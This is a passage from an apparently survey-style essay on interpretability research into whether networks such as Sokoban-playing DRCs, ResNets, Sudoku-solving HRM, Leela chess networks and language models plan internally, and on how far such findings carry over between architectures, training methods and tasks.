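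In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation between guessing and steady refinement. They started several networks of this kind from slightly different memories and measured how long they took to solve puzzles. On hard puzzles, a tiny difference in the starting memory could make a network take many times longer. The slow runs stayed near almost-correct answers, such as a dead end in a maze or a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit, before moving on to the solution.

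To see how this behaviour develops, they trained a small looped transformer to solve eight equations with eight unknowns in arithmetic modulo 3. Early in training, the network settled on the nearest wrong answer. After about 150,000 training steps, its accuracy jumped and the wrong answers stopped being stable, so it could approach one and leave it again. Unknowns that need several steps of elimination caused these detours, but those that follow by direct substitution did not. At least in this small network, leaving wrong answers developed together with the ability to solve problems that need several steps, which looks more like trial and error than lucky guessing.

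### Why repetition alone doesn't settle the matter

The DRC, HRM and TRM all solve more puzzles when they run for longer. But so would a program that guessed at random until it found a correct answer, since a Sudoku solution is easy to check. Extra steps let a network build on earlier results, but solving more puzzles doesn't show that it does.

The case for planning is stronger in the DRC than in HRM because researchers know what many of the DRC's intermediate results are. They can see "down" on one square lead to "down" on the next, and they can make the network plan a route through a wall by turning a negative value positive. For HRM, they know which part of the memory matters but not which partial results it contains or how one leads to another. HRM may build on partial results that nobody has learned to read, or it may mostly move from one complete candidate solution to the next.

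A similar intervention could help decide between these possibilities. Researchers could find where HRM represents its current digit for one cell, change a 4 to a 7 partway through a run and track the other cells. If HRM works from partial results, the cells that depend on the changed one should adjust as the rules of Sudoku require. If it jumps between complete candidates, those cells should stay the same or all change together. The edit would have to change many of the numbers in HRM's memory at once, because Rodrigues and Kang found that the information HRM relies on is spread widely across them.

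Training may explain part of the difference. HRM's training compares a complete grid with the solution after every round. Ren and Liu point out that this pushes the network to solve the whole puzzle in each round. The DRC is rewarded for every box it places, so even a plan for one box can increase its reward.

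## Comparisons that change the architecture, the training or the task

The DRC, which plays Sokoban, and HRM, which solves Sudokus, differ in architecture, training and task, so comparing them can't show which difference made the DRC's plans so much easier to find. Few published comparisons change only one of the three, and those that come close mostly use small networks.

### What two networks can share

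Two networks can share an ability without sharing the procedure behind it. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet, Haiku planned its rhyme in advance and Gemma did not. Networks can also carry out the same kind of procedure with different parts. The attention heads in a transformer layer are interchangeable before training, so the third head in one separately trained copy may learn a function that the eighth head learns in another.

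Test scores can establish that two networks share an ability. Showing that they share a procedure requires probes and interventions on both networks, and showing that they share parts also requires a way to match those parts.

Trott describes a trained language model by its architecture, its starting weights and its training data, and lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

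- function: the parts do the same job
- development: they emerge at about the same point in training
- position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar fraction of the network's depth
- relations: they connect to other parts in the same way
- configuration: they occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights or activations

Trott considers only the match in function strictly necessary. The other four make a match more convincing and can help researchers find the mechanism in a new model.

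Trott compared previous-token heads in nine copies of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each head, Trott averaged the share of attention that each token gives to the one before it at 16 points in training. Strong previous-token heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between copies of different sizes. But in the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others.

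High correlations are easy to get here because two curves that rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so even the evidence that their functions match is incomplete. This is about the easiest case for finding a match, since the mechanism is very simple and the training data are identical. If the heads' positions vary even here, there is little reason to expect the twelfth head in layer 12 of another chess network to do what its counterpart does in Leela.

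Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between procedures and parts in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Under weak universality, separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms but may represent them differently. Under strong universality, their representations also become alike. The survey finds more support for the weak version, since similar attention patterns and circuits turn up in many models. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from scores of how similar two sets of activations are, which recent studies have found fragile.

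### Sokoban without a memory

The best comparison of architectures comes from Sokoban. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. each trained a ResNet, a convolutional network in which each block adds its output to its input. A ResNet has no memory of earlier moves, so it must choose each move from the current board alone. Both groups used the same levels and reinforcement learning method as for their DRCs, so only the architecture changed, though that includes the number of layers and weights.

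Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block ResNet. As in the DRC, probes given the activations at a single square could predict what would happen there. Their predictions of box pushes improved from block to block until about the tenth, and their predictions of the player's steps until about the sixteenth. The network may therefore work out the boxes' routes first and then the player's. A nine-layer version of the DRC that runs its layers once per move has a similar order, with box pushes readable in layers 6 to 8 and the player's steps in layers 8 and 9. In Trott's terms, this is a match in relations as well as in function.

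Adding the probes' directions to the ResNet's activations made it take the longer of two routes, as it had with the DRC. The directions had to be four times as strong as for the DRC, but they worked very well in the first block, even though the probes were less accurate there. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan in that block and refines it later. But such a strong intervention that early might also change what the later blocks receive as the board. The ResNet had a working plan by its tenth block in two of the four levels they illustrate. They call the evidence preliminary.

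Taufeeque and colleagues trained a different ResNet for much longer. Their probe for box directions scored 84.5%, compared with 86.4% for the DRC, on a measure that combines the share of predicted pushes that are correct with the share of actual pushes the probe finds. The two scores come from levels of different difficulty, so they are only roughly comparable. The probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. However, the ResNet solved only 59.4% of medium levels, while the DRC solved 76.6% with less than half as many weights. Their evidence about the ResNet comes from probes, so Bush's experiment is the only evidence that a ResNet uses its plans.

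Waiting before the first move helps the DRC but can't help a ResNet, which repeats the same calculation if the board hasn't changed. The ResNet's plans improved from layer to layer but not from move to move. A network therefore shouldn't have to benefit from extra time to count as planning, because that benefit depends on having a memory to build on.

Smaller changes to the DRC had smaller effects. Bush and colleagues compared the nine-layer version with one that runs a single layer nine times, so both apply nine layers in sequence per move. The nine-layer version solved 94.2% of new levels and the single-layer version 84.9%. Five steps of waiting let the nine-layer version solve a further 5.3% of medium levels and the single-layer version a further 0.8%. In both versions, the researchers could read plans from the activations and use them to steer the network. Taufeeque and colleagues also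 tested a DRC that runs one layer once per move. Its plans were readable too, but much less accurate far ahead.

The ResNet and all the DRCs are convolutional, which could be why they store a plan square by square. A transformer trained on Sokoban with the same rewards would be a harder test of whether other architectures do the same.

### Language models with different attention

In ordinary attention, each head has its own queries and keys, which together determine the positions it attends to, and its own values, which determine the information it copies from them. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values but keep separate queries. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the 28 heads in each layer share four sets of keys and values.

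Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this sharing concentrates a mechanism in fewer heads. The study compares Pythia, which uses ordinary attention, with Qwen2.5 on three tasks. In one, the model has to complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". In another, it has to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and in the third it has to recall facts. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until 80% of the model's performance was gone:

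| Heads removed | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the mango | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated random tokens | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts known to every model in the family | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

The models can do the same tasks, but one family depends on far fewer heads. This doesn't show that grouped-query attention is the reason, because the families also differ in training data, in how they split text into tokens and in the training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The prompts for the factual questions differed too. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they use grouped-query attention would show whether it is the reason.

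In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the head that was crucial for both tracking names and recalling facts was in the first layer. Everything the model computes later depends on that layer, so removing the head may garble the input rather than destroy a mechanism for either task. Venkatesh found that removing heads in other layers did no such damage, but this doesn't rule out that explanation. Testing the models on unrelated tasks after removing the same head would be a better check.

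Comparisons with Mamba, the state-space model, change even more. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Mamba's activations that vary most with the updates to its memory. When they disturbed these parts, Mamba became much worse at completing nine kinds of fact, such as a country's capital. Perplexity, which rises as a model gives the correct word less probability, went from 40 to 231 for capitals and roughly tripled on average across the nine kinds. In GPT-2 Small, a transformer of similar size, a comparable disturbance lowered perplexity for seven of the nine.

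Mohan and colleagues conclude that Mamba's recall depends strongly on its recurrent updates. That may be right about Mamba, but the contrast with transformers is hard to interpret. A transformer has no such updates, so the researchers couldn't have disturbed the same thing in both models. GPT-2 Small was also worse than Mamba at all nine kinds of fact before the disturbance, so its performance had less room to fall. The training data differed too, since GPT-2 Small was trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles and Mamba on a much larger and more varied collection.

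Their result carries over better to models related to Mamba. In Mamba, nearly all information seemed to pass through a bottleneck in layer 20, and amplifying certain activations there improved its scores. The researchers then looked for similar bottlenecks in related models. Across seven models and six benchmarks, amplification raised scores by an average of 8.27%. They chose the settings separately for each model, so this is evidence that the bottlenecks have a similar function, but not that they are in the same position.

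### Chess networks with different training

Chess networks can learn from a strong program's judgements, from games they play against themselves, or from written records of games. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did the first of these. They took 10 million human games and had the chess program Stockfish, which searches ahead, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers to reproduce the estimates without any search, and compared them with other networks:

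| Network, without tree search | Source of its training | Puzzles solved | Rating against bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | Stockfish's estimates | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela's value network | Self-play | 95.9% | 2318 |
| Leela's policy network | Self-play | 88.6% | 2224 |
| AlphaZero's policy network | Self-play | 56.1% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Text | 66.5% | 1755 |

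A network got credit for a puzzle only if it found the whole solution. Just 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the transformers' training data, so memorised positions can't explain the scores. Very different training can therefore produce the same ability, at least to some degree.

The table can't show which kind of training works best. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the networks differ in several ways, including whether they receive the whole game or only the current position. They also use different amounts of computation. The transformer rates each legal move in a separate pass, and a value network evaluates the position after each move, so both typically need about 30 passes per position. A policy network ranks all the moves in one pass. The fairest comparison is therefore between the transformer and Leela's value network, which were almost equally good.

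These scores also aren't evidence of shared look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a transformer version of Leela, but this table uses a convolutional version, and their finding doesn't show that the convolutional version looks ahead too.

Ruoss and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on three targets taken from the same games: the value of each move, the value of each position, and Stockfish's preferred move. They published their code, data and weights, so Jenner's patching experiments could be repeated on these networks. This would be a cleaner test of whether look-ahead depends on what a chess network learns to predict, because the architecture and the game would stay the same.

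### Chess with shuffled pieces

Chess960 keeps nearly all the rules of chess but shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start, so memorised openings are useless but the ability to follow moves should still work. According to an appendix of *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a small, 9-million-parameter version of the Stockfish-trained transformer was rated 2054 against bots in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960. Lichess rates Chess960 separately, so the two ratings are not quite comparable, but on a single scale a player rated 515 points below an opponent would expect to score about 5% of the points.

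*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) seems to find the opposite. In that study, a transformer trained to imitate moves played legal moves even in positions very unlike its training data. Compared with programs that search, however, it adapted its strategy only partly to Chess960 and to Horde, a variant in which one side has a large mass of pawns. Against players on Lichess, it was nearly as good at Chess960 as at ordinary chess.

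The choice of opponent could explain much of this. People also lose their opening knowledge in Chess960, so a network that gets worse may still rank as high among them. A search program can still calculate every line, so it exploits the network's mistakes as before. But the two networks also differed in training, so confirming this explanation would require testing the same network against both kinds of opponent. Whatever the explanation, these networks are much better at following the rules in strange positions than at finding good moves there.

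In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes on the internal activations of the 270-million-parameter transformer to detect six ideas that chess players use, such as control of the centre and well-placed knights. They trained the probes on ordinary positions, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. Accuracy for knights fell from 83.6% to 72.4% with their best method, and for the centre from 77.2% to 72.9%. Across all the methods and ideas, accuracy fell by between 1 and 12 percentage points, a lower range than the "10-20%" given in the paper's summary.

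Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. But they trained the probes on ordinary chess, so the probes might miss an idea that the network represents slightly differently in Chess960. Probes trained only on Chess960 also did badly, but they had just 40 examples of each idea. Probe accuracy also fell in deeper layers, to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. The researchers describe these layers as drifting towards "alien representations". A simpler explanation is that a network close to choosing its move no longer needs to store whether a knight is well placed.

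None of this tests look-ahead directly, because a network could follow sequences of moves well in Chess960 and still play badly if it misjudges the unfamiliar positions they lead to.

### The same design in another game

Bush and colleagues also kept the DRC's design and training method but changed the game to Mini PacMan, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze as the player eats food. After eating a power pill, the player can eat the ghosts for 20 turns.

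The researchers first looked for the player's direction into each square, as in Sokoban, and found little sign of it. After some experimenting, they found that probes could predict which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps. Probes were much better at predicting both the squares and the direction when they were also given the neighbouring squares. The network may spread the direction over several squares, or it may store only the squares, from which the probe infers the direction.

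In the paper's examples, the predicted squares usually form a connected path, often leading to a pill or an edible ghost. The network seems to change large parts of its plan more often than in Sokoban, and it doesn't plan to the end of the game. This makes sense because a ghost can block a long route at any moment, while nothing in Sokoban moves unless the player does.

This comparison changes only the task, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tried different kinds of information until one worked, which makes a chance success more likely, and they didn't change the predicted path to see whether the player would follow it. They call the results very preliminary. At most, the results show that the DRC represents its near future in both games, and the procedure that builds those representations could be quite different in each.

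### Which findings have held up elsewhere

| Finding | Network and training | Task | Found elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future moves affect the present one | Leela transformer, imitation of search | Chess puzzles | Only in further studies of the same network |
| Changing a stored route changes behaviour | DRC, reinforcement learning | Sokoban | Yes, in other DRCs and, less firmly, a ResNet |
| Waiting improves play | DRC, reinforcement learning | Sokoban | Yes, in other DRCs; a ResNet can't benefit |
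| Upcoming squares are readable | DRC, reinforcement learning | Mini PacMan | Similar to Sokoban, but without an intervention |
| Previous-token heads emerge at a similar time | Pythia, text prediction | English stories | Yes, in 36 models of four sizes |
| Very few heads carry a task | Qwen2.5, text prediction | Names, patterns and facts | In three sizes, but not in Pythia |
| A rhyme word shapes the line before it | Claude 3.5 Haiku, text prediction and further training | Couplets | Partly, in some open models |
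| Angles replace numbers in addition | One-layer transformer, solved examples | Addition modulo 113 | Yes, in a diffusion model working with images |

None of the successful replications changes the architecture, the training and the task all at once, as going from Leela to a language model would.

### From a chess network to a language model

p.b., who disputes that Leela reasons, began with language models in mind. If transformers can learn only patterns, p.b. thought, language models may need new breakthroughs to reach human ability. But p.b. concedes that the chess results don't transfer cleanly, because a language model isn't limited to a single forward pass when it solves a problem.

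Unlike Leela, a language model can write down a move, read it back and work out the reply. This difference matters more for negative results than for positive ones. If Leela did not look ahead, language models might still be able to reason. But one example is enough to show that something is possible, and Leela shows that training can produce look-ahead inside a single pass of a transformer. It doesn't show how common this is in language models, which have less need of it if they can write the moves out.

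The opposite argument is that networks trained under similar pressures should find similar solutions. The Sokoban results support this, since networks with and without a memory both learned to store the boxes' routes. The modular addition results do too, since a transformer and an image-generating network both used trigonometry. Trott found that development curves were more alike among larger models, which would fit the idea that better networks converge, although the largest model had only 410 million parameters.

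But a shared training objective isn't enough for a finding about one network to hold for another. Copies of the same transformer either failed to search graphs or searched them almost perfectly, depending on the mix of easy and hard graphs they were trained on. Haiku and Gemma both learned mainly by predicting text, yet they wrote their rhymes in different ways. The argument from a shared objective therefore works best for networks that learn the same task from similar examples. Leela learned from positions in which a search had picked out good moves, while most text has many acceptable next words and wasn't produced by a search. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, where a checker can reject a wrong answer, is closer to Leela's training, but it rewards a whole written solution and not the work done in a single pass.

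The methods may transfer more easily than the findings. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering and several other techniques to Mamba and to models that process images, with mixed success. Jenner's experiments would still be difficult to repeat on some current language models. Many divide their layers into groups of weights called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Patching an activation can change which experts later layers use, so a drop in performance might come from the missing information or from the change of experts. In Leela, researchers could cut one connection between two squares and leave the network's other connections unchanged.
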